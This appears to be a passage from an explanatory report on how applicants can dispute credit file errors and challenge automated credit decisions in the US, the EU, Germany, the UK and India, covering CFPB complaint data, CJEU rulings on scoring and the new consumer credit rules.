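People who are unhappy with the outcome of a dispute can complain to the CFPB, which sends the complaint to the company and requires a response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, of which about 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting. In 2019, the CFPB received about 352,000 complaints of all kinds. One person can add several complaints to these totals, since someone with a single false record can complain about the furnisher and all three bureaus in one session.

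Companies choose a category when they close a complaint. "Non-monetary relief" includes correcting a credit report. "Explanation" means that the company explained its position but provided no relief, and "administrative response" means that it could not act, for example because it suspected fraud or an unauthorised sender. In 2025, companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, 51% with an explanation and 10% with an administrative response.

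The rates behind these averages differ widely between the bureaus. ProPublica analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had dropped by about half by October. Equifax, which was under the new order, showed no similar decline. ProPublica notes that the declines coincided with the cuts at the CFPB.

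#### Are most of the complaints genuine?

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and blame credit repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative records, including true ones. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints, but did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline in relief it gives consumers. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints that lack enough documentation to an internal channel. The CFPB under its new leadership largely agrees with the bureaus, and also blames social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people.

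The National Consumer Law Center (2026) answers that most complaints reflect real problems. It cites the CFPB's finding that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. It also argues that if one person in five has an error on a credit report, as the FTC found, a small rise in the share of people who complain would produce millions more complaints.

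Neither argument is conclusive. The 3% figure covers only the complaints that companies flagged, and it predates the surge of 2025. That year companies returned about 470,000 complaints of all kinds because they suspected fraud, and one large bureau, which the CFPB does not name, returned more than 90% of them. That concentration may reflect the bureau's methods more than the complaints themselves. On the other side, complaints have roughly doubled in each of the past two years, but errors in credit files are unlikely to have done the same. Much of the growth probably comes from easier ways to complain, which both honest people and credit repair companies can use.

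A surge in bad complaints also can't easily explain Experian's figures. If complaints doubled and the number of people getting relief stayed the same, a relief rate of 20% would fall to 10%, not below 1%. Equifax had a similar surge, but its relief rate didn't fall as far. Experian must have changed how it handled complaints, how it classified them, or both.

#### Why a relief rate is not a correction rate

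A relief rate of 1% covers only complaints made to the CFPB, so it does not show what share of disputed mistakes a bureau corrects. Most disputes go directly to the bureaus and never reach the CFPB, and the bureaus do not publish the results. TransUnion alone had 38 million disputed items in 2021, while the CFPB received 994,000 complaints about all companies that year.

In 88% of credit reporting complaints to the CFPB in 2025, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. A bureau that corrected every obvious error when first asked could therefore still have a low relief rate, because only the harder or weaker cases would be left. In 2024, about 30% of credit reporting complaints were about improper use of a report, such as an inquiry the person did not recognise, rather than errors in it.

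The categories are also unreliable. The CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. Its annual report says that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often chose "explanation" even though the person had received relief. If TransUnion now corrects some files through its internal channel, those corrections may not count either. Relief counts can also overstate the number of real errors, since some of the deleted records are accurate.

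The total number of complaints closed with relief can rise even when one bureau's relief rate falls sharply. The CFPB said the three big bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Given Experian's rate, almost all of the 2025 cases must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. The data therefore supports the narrower but still worrying conclusion that people who complained about Experian in 2025 were far less likely to get a recorded correction than a year earlier. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of them had a real error.

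### The 2026 changes to the complaint portal

The CFPB has made it harder to complain about a credit bureau before disputing the item with the bureau itself. On 27 January 2026, the bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to tell people to contact the bureau first. About a week later, the CFPB added three pages of notices to its complaint form. According to the National Consumer Law Center, people must now confirm that they have disputed the item with the bureau and waited 45 days.

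The driver, whose dispute reached the bureau on day 3, must therefore wait until about day 48 to complain. A company normally has 15 days to respond but can take up to 60, so a final answer might not arrive until day 108. That wait is realistic, because the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that average response times at all three bureaus had risen above 50 days by mid-2025.

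The CFPB says the change brings its portal into line with the FCRA, which has a procedure for complaints that follow a dispute. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the later law that created the complaint system does not require people to file a dispute first. The center also points out that some people complain because they could not submit a dispute. The CFPB's database shows almost 16,000 such people in 2025.

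It may also be difficult to check whether people disputed a problem before complaining about it. Since 2020, about 90% of people complaining about each bureau have said they did. But by mid-2025 Equifax confirmed only about 37% of these earlier disputes and TransUnion about 30%, while Experian's figure generally matched or exceeded what people reported. The bureaus probably record or search for earlier disputes differently, since it is unlikely that Equifax's and TransUnion's customers misremember so much more often than Experian's. A rule that relies on the bureaus' records could therefore turn away people who followed the procedure.

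The CFPB announced further changes to its complaint portal on 24 June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). People who create an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number. Companies have a new manual on how to use each closing category, which should make future relief rates easier to compare. The CFPB is also considering a category that would let the credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not filed a dispute first.

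Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* that the CFPB said in August it would stop publishing people's own descriptions of their complaints because it considered them one-sided. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, objected that the removal hurts consumers. The descriptions were never a representative sample, but they let outsiders see what a complaint was about. If a bureau closed a complaint "with explanation", researchers can no longer use the description to tell whether the person was disputing a false debt or trying to erase a real one.

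## What can applicants demand under European Union law?

In the European Union, a refused applicant can ask the credit bureau to explain how it arrived at a score if the lender relied heavily on it. The applicant can also get a copy of the data behind the score and make the bureau correct mistakes. A newer law, which took effect on 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask the lender for a human review, but many member states have been late to implement it.

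The older rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state. It covers almost any organisation that handles information about people, so it is broader than US credit reporting law. A ride-hailing company that holds a driver's platform work record, or a carmaker that stores telematics data, must answer the driver's request just as a credit bureau must.

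### Seeing and correcting the data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. The organisation must also disclose who has received the data and, if the data came from someone else, whatever the organisation knows about the source. If the ride-hailing driver lived in the EU, the bureau's answer should show the false late payment and name the card issuer that reported it.

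Article 16 then lets the driver demand that the bureau correct the record without undue delay. The bureau normally has one month to respond to either request, can take two more months for complex cases, and usually can't charge a fee. Article 18 lets the driver ask the bureau to stop using a disputed record while checking it. Article 19 generally requires the bureau to tell everyone who received the false record about the correction, whereas a US bureau notifies only the companies the applicant names.

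### When software decides alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban, so a company can break it even if no applicant objects. There are three exceptions:

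- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same safeguards in national laws that authorise automated decisions. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software decides.

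### The SCHUFA judgment

These rules are hard to apply when one company produces the score and another refuses the loan. The CJEU addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

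SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how much each counted, because it considered them trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

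The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made an automated decision. The lender might have to explain its refusal, but it could not explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ might therefore never learn how the score was calculated, even if both companies obeyed the law. The driver faces the same problem when a lender gives "credit score too low" as its reason.

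The CJEU closed the gap by treating the production of the score as a decision in its own right. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and that SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The score also had to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that a bureau makes an automated decision by producing a score if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

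SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the only German provision that could authorise its scoring, but doubted that it was enough because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left this question to the Wiesbaden court. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Wiesbaden court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan.

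### How strongly must the lender rely on the score?

The CJEU did not set a threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, a phrase it took from the Wiesbaden court's question. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on that court's description of how lenders behave. The judgment settles the case of a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but leaves other cases open. The table applies the judgment to the driver's score of 595.

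| How the lender uses the score | Has the bureau made an automated decision? |
|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 620 | Yes, since this is very close to the facts in the SCHUFA case |
| A loan officer makes the decision but refuses almost everyone below 620 | Probably, because low scores still lead to refusal in almost all cases |
| The lender's own model combines the score with income and other data | Unclear |
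| A loan officer weighs the score with other evidence and often lends to people below 620 | Probably not |

The earlier example of a lender's own model, in which the false late payment pushed the driver's estimated risk above the lender's limit, falls under the unclear case. The score decided the driver's application, but an applicant with the same score and a much higher income might have got the loan. A court would find the score decisive if it considered only this driver's application, but might not if it asked whether low scores nearly always lead to refusal at this lender.

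The judgment supports both approaches. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about what banks generally do, while the CJEU's final answer refers to a contract with "that person". A lender can still draw strongly on a score even if it requires more than a good score to approve a loan, because the court's finding concerned what happened to people with low scores.

It is also unclear whether a higher price counts as a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court said that the score normally determines "whether and how" a lender deals with someone, which could include the interest rate, but OQ's case involved a refusal. A driver who gets a loan at 12% instead of 8% would have to argue that the extra cost is significant.

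Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, correctly stresses that the judgment concerned only scores from outside the lender. But a lender whose own model refuses people without human involvement makes an automated decision itself, so the driver would have Article 22 rights against the lender. The lender still could not explain the outside score, so the gap that the CJEU tried to close would remain unless the lender also drew strongly on that score.

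Applicants may find it hard to prove that a lender relied on a score, because the lender knows how it uses the score, but the bureau may not and the applicant almost certainly doesn't. The same score can count as an automated decision when one bank buys it but not when another does, depending on how each uses it. An applicant who wants an explanation from the bureau should therefore first ask the lender, in writing, what part the score played.

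### What counts as an explanation?

When a company makes an automated decision about someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

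The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company had told CK only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it went to court claiming that a trade secret protected it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this explanation was not enough, and the ruling became final. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK then went to another court.

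That court noticed that the information CK had received appeared to be false. The score Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good, yet the company's actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
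- the value that the formula gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the company had used the formula it disclosed.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain terms, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It must do this even if its model is complicated.

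The court also held that a company cannot meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual can be useful without revealing the whole model.

A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. A well-written paragraph would not have shown CK that Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone company a different assessment. The CJEU partly addressed this problem by ruling that she could demand the actual assessment and an explanation of why it differed from the one she had received.

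#### Trade secrets

A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. It might, for example, let the applicant know which factors mattered most while keeping the exact formula secret.

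An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that this law could not apply, because EU law requires a case-by-case decision and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. SCHUFA's blanket refusal to tell OQ which factors it used would be hard to defend under this ruling.

The procedure gives the applicant an independent check on secrecy claims, but it can be slow. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025.

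### What the driver could ask the bureau

Suppose the driver's lender uses a strict cut-off of 620, so the bureau has made an automated decision. The driver asks for a copy of the file and an explanation of the score. The next table shows three answers the bureau might give, based on the invented scorecard.

| The bureau's answer | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "We considered your payments, card balances and length of credit history." | No. It does not show how the bureau used them |
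| A page of regression coefficients and weights of evidence | No. Most applicants could not understand it |
| "Your file shows one late payment, which took your score from 640 to 595." | Probably, if the bureau also explains the other data it used |

The third answer lets the driver find the mistake. A bureau could also truthfully say that the driver would have reached 620 with much lower card balances. That answer alone probably would not meet the CJEU's standard, because the driver could not tell from it that the bureau had used the false record of a late payment. Whatever the bureau answers, the driver has a separate right to the file and can look for the record there.

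Once the bureau corrects the record, the driver can contest the score. But a bureau employee can only change the score, not approve the loan the driver wants, so the lender's duties matter too.

### What the new Consumer Credit Directive adds

Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new law on consumer credit, places those duties on the lender. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A driver who buys a car mainly to carry passengers may not count as a consumer, and could then rely only on the GDPR. US law leaves a similar gap for business loans.

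Under Article 18 of the Council of the EU's final text, an applicant can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. It is enough that the lender used a score as part of an automated assessment. The applicant does not have to prove that software alone made the decision or that the lender relied heavily on the score.

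Applicants can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. They can then give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. According to the directive's preamble, however, the lender does not have to approve the loan after the review.

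The driver could show the reviewer a bank statement proving that the payment arrived on time, without waiting for the bureau to correct the file. A reviewer who considers the statement could approve the loan that day, but one who only rechecks the score will see 595 and refuse. The directive does not specify how thorough the review must be.

A lender cannot explain how a credit bureau calculated a score, so an applicant may need to ask the bureau for that explanation and ask the lender how it used the score.

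#### Earlier warning of a bad record

The directive also requires that people be told of any arrears within 30 days of their entry in a credit database. If the card issuer reported the false late payment on 1 March, the driver should know about it by 31 March. The driver could then have the record corrected before going to the car dealership, instead of finding it after a refusal.

If a lender refuses an application because of a credit database search, it must tell the applicant, promptly and free of charge, the result of the search, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. Database operators must have procedures to keep their data accurate and up to date, and member states must ensure that people can challenge what a database holds on them.

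#### What data lenders may use

Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. They cannot use data from social networks or the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. They also cannot base the assessment on credit history alone.

This last rule appears to forbid a lender from relying only on a score calculated from a credit file. But the duty to assess applicants thoroughly applies before a lender enters into a loan agreement, and a lender that uses a cut-off to turn people away early could argue that it never reached that stage. Courts may have to decide, because the argument is weak if the duty is meant to ensure that applicants are treated fairly, and stronger if it is meant only to stop people from borrowing too much.

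A ride-hailing driver's platform earnings should be acceptable because they are evidence of income. Passenger ratings are more doubtful, and hard braking is difficult to describe as a financial or economic circumstance. A lender using telematics data would have to explain why it was relevant and necessary for that loan. Location records also risk revealing health or religion, for example through regular trips to a clinic or a mosque.

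The directive regulates pricing less strictly. A lender that uses automated processing to personalise an offer must tell the applicant, but this duty does not require it to reveal what someone with a better score would pay.

### Which states have put the directive into law?

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws and have until 20 November 2026 to apply them. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for failing to report by the first deadline that they had fully adopted the directive, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia are not on the agency's list.

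On 1 October 2026 the Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states two more months to transpose the Consumer Credit Directive into national law, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). It can refer states that miss this deadline to the CJEU. Germany passed its transposing law in April 2026, and Austria adopted a new consumer credit act that took effect on 20 November, according to a trade association's press release in APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

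These delays matter because a directive generally does not bind a private lender until the state has written it into national law. In a state that is late, the driver can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but probably cannot demand a human review under the directive itself. The delay does not affect the driver's GDPR rights.

### Germany's new rules on scoring

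Germany used the same law to replace the provision that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) adds section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act. The section covers both producing and using a score, and is meant to authorise automated scoring under the second exception in Article 22.

German law bars companies from calculating credit scores with a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, the GDPR's special categories of data, or payments into and out of bank accounts. The expert said Dun & Bradstreet's score for CK drew on her date of birth, address and sex, so it would be unlawful in Germany today.

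Section 37a also restricts which unpaid debts a credit bureau can count, as the old law did. The main debts it can count are those that a court has confirmed or the debtor has acknowledged. A bureau can also count an undisputed debt if the creditor has sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account. It can also count arrears serious enough for the creditor to end the contract without notice, if the creditor has given the same warning.

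A single wrongly reported late payment should therefore rarely affect a German score. The driver would normally have received letters about the debt first, and could have disputed it to stop the bureau from counting it under the reminder rule. Mistakes are still possible, for instance if the card issuer wrongly records that it sent the reminders.

A company that produces a score must disclose, on request, the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the criteria that influenced the score most, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The company must keep this information for a year. People have the right to contest a decision based on the score and to have a human make the decision.

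#### Objections to the ban on address and bank data

Bitkom objects to the absolute ban on using address and account data. The credit bureau CRIF argued in its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register that an earlier draft of section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act partly violated EU law (*Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit*, 2024).

The SCHUFA judgment gives this objection some support. In it, the CJEU said that member states cannot add their own conditions to some of the GDPR's grounds for using data, or fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's. A flat ban on address data might do that. But Article 22 allows a state to authorise automated decisions only with suitable safeguards, and Germany can argue that the ban is one of them.

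The ban on using bank payment data in credit scores also has a drawback, because FinRegLab's US findings suggest that such data could have helped Germans with little credit history. But account records also show where people shop, which doctors they pay and which causes they support. German lenders can presumably still ask for bank statements to check an applicant's income, since the directive requires them to consider income, but they can't use the payments to calculate a score.

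### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a much simpler score in March 2026. Before that, it used more than 250 criteria to calculate six scores for different industries, according to lecture slides by Blasek (2025). The "basic score" it showed to consumers differed from the one businesses saw, as the business information association BIIA notes. An applicant could therefore look up a SCHUFA score without learning what the bank would see.

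SCHUFA's new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for 12 criteria, so people can calculate it themselves. SCHUFA says they now see the same score as companies. Giving applicants the actual calculation in a form they can follow goes further than the CJEU requires. SCHUFA says it began working on transparency in 2022, before the judgment, so the judgment can't be the only reason for the change. But the old system would have been difficult to explain to each person who asked.

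The new score is also a rare real-world test of the argument that people will game a public formula. Some early complaints suggest that it does influence behaviour, though not always by making people better borrowers. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes people who felt they had to avoid switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider because they might lose points.

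The federation reviewed cases that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers picked these cases because they were striking, so the sample does not show how common such problems are. Most of the cases it describes concern scores that may be correct but seem unfair. One man had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, but scored only 695. A 22-year-old complained that the score penalised him for short contracts and a short credit history, which are normal at his age.

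The GDPR offers little to applicants who dispute a score based on accurate data. They can find out why they received the score and give their side, but the right to correct false data does not help them. When one man asked the German credit agency SCHUFA to review a score he disagreed with, it replied that the score was correct and could not be changed.

Other cases involved access and correction. One person said that SCHUFA would correct its record of how long he had lived at his address only if he paid for an official certificate, and that it had not told him where the data came from. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had received no reply a month later. If these accounts are accurate, it is still not easy to correct the data used in the formula, even though the formula is transparent.

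Section 37a, which took effect after these complaints, bans "address data" but does not specify whether this includes how long someone has lived at an address, a question the address case raises. Applicants also cannot tell a lender's cut-off from their score. A person can calculate that they have 695 points without knowing whether their bank requires 650 or 750.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

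Data protection authorities can also fine lenders that do not explain automated refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income. The bank described its scoring method only in general terms and would not say why it had refused him. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and did not properly answer their questions.

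Authorities imposed both fines on lenders that failed to explain their own decisions. The fines show that authorities will act when a lender has the information and withholds it, but they don't settle how much a credit bureau must reveal about a score it supplies to lenders.

### The AI Act and proposed changes to Article 22

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. According to the Consumer Credit Directive's preamble, such systems are classed as high-risk because they determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. Companies that develop or use high-risk systems have duties concerning data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

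Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask the lender for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will add little for people whom the GDPR and the directive already protect. It could help a driver who borrows for business from a lender that involves a person in the decision, since that driver might fall outside both. But lawyers disagree about whether a traditional scorecard is an AI system.

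The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. An applicant who wants to rely on the Act should check which date applies.

The Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR at the same time. Under the proposed wording, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automatic refusals, because applicants could no longer argue that a loan officer could have decided instead. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the change. Applicants would keep the right to contest a decision, and their right to a human review under the Consumer Credit Directive does not depend on Article 22.

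## How do the rules differ in the United Kingdom, India and Vietnam?

A refused applicant in the United Kingdom can correct their credit file and ask for a human review of an automated refusal. In India, lenders and credit bureaus must pay people ₹100 (about a dollar) for each day a correction is late. Vietnam requires a person's consent before a lender uses their credit information to score them, but this requirement is little help to someone who has already consented and been refused.

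### Correcting a UK credit file

The UK kept the GDPR as national law after it left the EU, so people can still get a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says that credit bureaus don't need a person's consent to hold a file on them. The three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, must each provide a free "statutory report". They also sell subscriptions, but people don't need one to see their file.

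Section 159 of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* sets out how to correct a file. The ride-hailing driver tells the bureau that the late payment is false and could do harm if it stays. The bureau marks the entry "account query" while it checks, and has 28 days to reply that it has removed the entry, changed it or done nothing. CPAG, a charity that advises people on benefits and debt, suggests writing to the lender that supplied the record and sending the bureau a copy, since the bureau has to ask the lender anyway.

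If the bureau keeps the entry or does not answer, the driver has another 28 days to send it a notice of correction of up to 200 words. The bureau must include the notice whenever it passes on information based on that entry. Experian's *Notice of correction* tells people to send a notice to every bureau that holds the entry and advises against naming any organisation. If Experian and the person can't agree on the wording, Experian can ask the ICO to review it. The notice helps only if someone at the lender reads it, as with the statement that Americans can add to their files.

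The 28-day limit applies to the bureau but not to the lender whose records it needs to check, which is one reason bureaus miss the deadline. In 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders and bureaus, surveyed adults who had raised a query or dispute with a bureau. Its *Credit Information Market Study* (2026) reports that 35% received a response within a month, 22% waited between one and three months, and 27% waited longer.

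### How much the UK bureaus disagree

The FCA's *Credit Information Market Study Interim Report* (2022) compared what the three bureaus held on the same people. The FCA picked one date of birth in each of 28 years and asked each bureau for its files on everyone born on those dates, as the files stood on 1 August 2019. It then matched the files by name, date of birth and postcode, which gave 39,809 people with exactly one file at each bureau.

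The FCA ranked these people by each bureau's score, divided them into ten equal groups from riskiest to safest, and compared the bureaus two at a time. Depending on the pair, the two bureaus put 16% to 29% of people in the same group and 16% to 36% at least three groups apart. So a person could be in the safest third at one bureau and only average at another.

These gaps come partly from differences between scoring models, because each UK bureau used its own, so the gaps are not a measure of error. The US comparison of 245 million people applied one model to all three files. The FCA considers the disagreement that comes from different models a sign of healthy competition.

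But the data also differed. For about 15% of people, the bureaus disagreed about whether the person was on the electoral roll. Income estimates from two of the bureaus were at least two groups apart for more than half of people. Depending on the bureau, between 8% and 14% of accounts came from companies that did not share data with all three.

The choice of bureau matters because lenders searched only one for 91% of the 165,641 applications the FCA examined, and for 89% of applications from people with thin files. A single entry can also lead to automatic refusal. Of the lenders the FCA asked, 45% said they would automatically refuse someone with an unpaid county court judgment (a court order to pay a debt) from the past year for at least some of their products, and 27% said the same of a default in the past year.

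Even so, the FCA found only a small effect on lending decisions. It looked at people who had successfully applied for credit cards, store cards, mail-order credit and current accounts, and set a threshold for each product at the score that 95% of them exceeded. Depending on the product, between 0.1% and 2.1% of these people would have fallen below the threshold if the lender had used another bureau.

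The FCA says this is probably an underestimate, because lenders also refuse many people whose scores are above such a threshold. The count also includes only people who got the product, so it leaves out refused applicants, like the driver, who would have succeeded with a different bureau's data. In a second simulation, which used the share of applicants accepted at each score, people with middling and low scores were the most likely to get a different answer. But that method overstates the effect of bad data, because it also counts differences between the scoring models.

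### The FCA's proposed reforms

In February 2026 the FCA proposed that a lender sharing data on a loan with one of the three big credit bureaus must share all its data on that loan with all three. Companies that now report to only one or two of these bureaus hold about 17% of regulated loans and other credit agreements. About 1,150 small lenders report to no bureau, and the FCA would let them continue not reporting, because new systems would be expensive for companies with so few customers.

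For the driver, this change would cut both ways. The card issuer's false late payment would reach all three files, so the driver could not escape it by finding a lender that uses another bureau. The FCA argues that errors would be easier to spot if the files were more alike. It also proposes several new duties for lenders:

- They would have 14 days to answer a bureau that has received a dispute under section 159, except in exceptional circumstances.
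- They would have to correct an error at every bureau they had sent it to, no later than their next regular report, which would be at least monthly. They would have to act sooner if they knew that a delay was likely to do serious financial harm, for example by holding up a mortgage.
- They would have to tell the court or the official register when a borrower has paid off a judgment. At present this is up to borrowers, who often don't know it. The register shows only about 12% of judgments as paid, and the FCA believes the true share is higher.

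The consultation closed on 1 May 2026, and the FCA (2026) said it was considering the responses. The rules would start 12 months after the FCA publishes the final version, so applicants can't rely on them before May 2027. A new industry body is working on a single place to order all three statutory reports and on a simpler dispute process.

### Automated refusals in the UK

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike the EU, the UK now generally allows companies to make fully automated decisions with significant effects if they offer safeguards. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

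The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. The company must give people information about the decision, let them put their case and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they want it. As in the EU, a decision counts as automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in it.

If the lender's software refuses everyone below 620, the driver can ask for a person to review the refusal and show that person the bank statement. It is less clear whether the driver can make the bureau explain the score. In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment treats the bureau's score as a decision in itself when lenders draw strongly on it. The CJEU gave that judgment after the UK left the EU, so UK courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. If they don't follow it, the driver may learn from the lender only that the score was too low, and will have to find the false record in the statutory report.

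The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans to base a statutory code of practice on it. An applicant whose request is unsuccessful can complain to the company. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that a statutory regime for handling such complaints began on 19 June 2026.

### Alerts and daily compensation in India

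India regulates its bureaus under the Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act 2005, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, sets the detailed rules. People can get one free full report from each bureau every year. Section 21 of the Act lets them ask a bureau or a lender to correct or complete a record, but the bureau can make the change only after the lender has certified it. As in the United States, the outcome of a dispute over a late payment therefore depends mainly on the card issuer's own records.

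According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, the RBI's 2025 directions on credit reporting require bureaus to alert people when a lender reads their file, provided the inquiry appears in their credit report. An alert about a loan the driver never applied for would be an early sign of fraud. Such alerts would not reveal the false late payment, because they show only that someone has read the file. The EU's duty to tell people about newly recorded arrears is more useful for finding such errors.

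A lender that rejects a request for correction must also give its reasons. If the card issuer replies that the payment arrived three days after the due date, the driver knows which claim to disprove with the bank statement.

The RBI announced the compensation rules on 26 October 2023, and they took effect six months later. If a lender or bureau has not resolved a complaint within 30 calendar days, the RBI circular entitles the person to ₹100 for each additionalday. The lender has 21 of those 30 days to send the bureau updated information, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *RBI's New Credit Reporting Rules Explained* (2025). If the driver's complaint took 75 days, he or she would be owed ₹4,500. The lender and the bureau share the cost in proportion, according to Business Standard's *Lenders and CIC to pay Rs 100 per day* (2023).

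The RBI has since shortened the routine reporting cycle as well, from two weeks to one, in its *Reserve Bank of India (Credit Information Companies) Amendment Directions, 2025*. For example, lenders must send data as of the 9th of the month by the 13th. Bureaus must load it and return any rejected records by the 16th, and lenders must fix those by the 20th. A repayment or correction should reach the file within days, compared with up to a month under the UK proposals.

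#### Does a daily penalty work better than a right to sue?

People can claim India's daily payment without proving a loss or showing that anyone was careless. An American who sues over a false record generally has to show that the bureau or furnisher investigated badly, and few people sue over one late payment. A company can therefore lose more money to small penalties it nearly always pays than to large ones it rarely pays.

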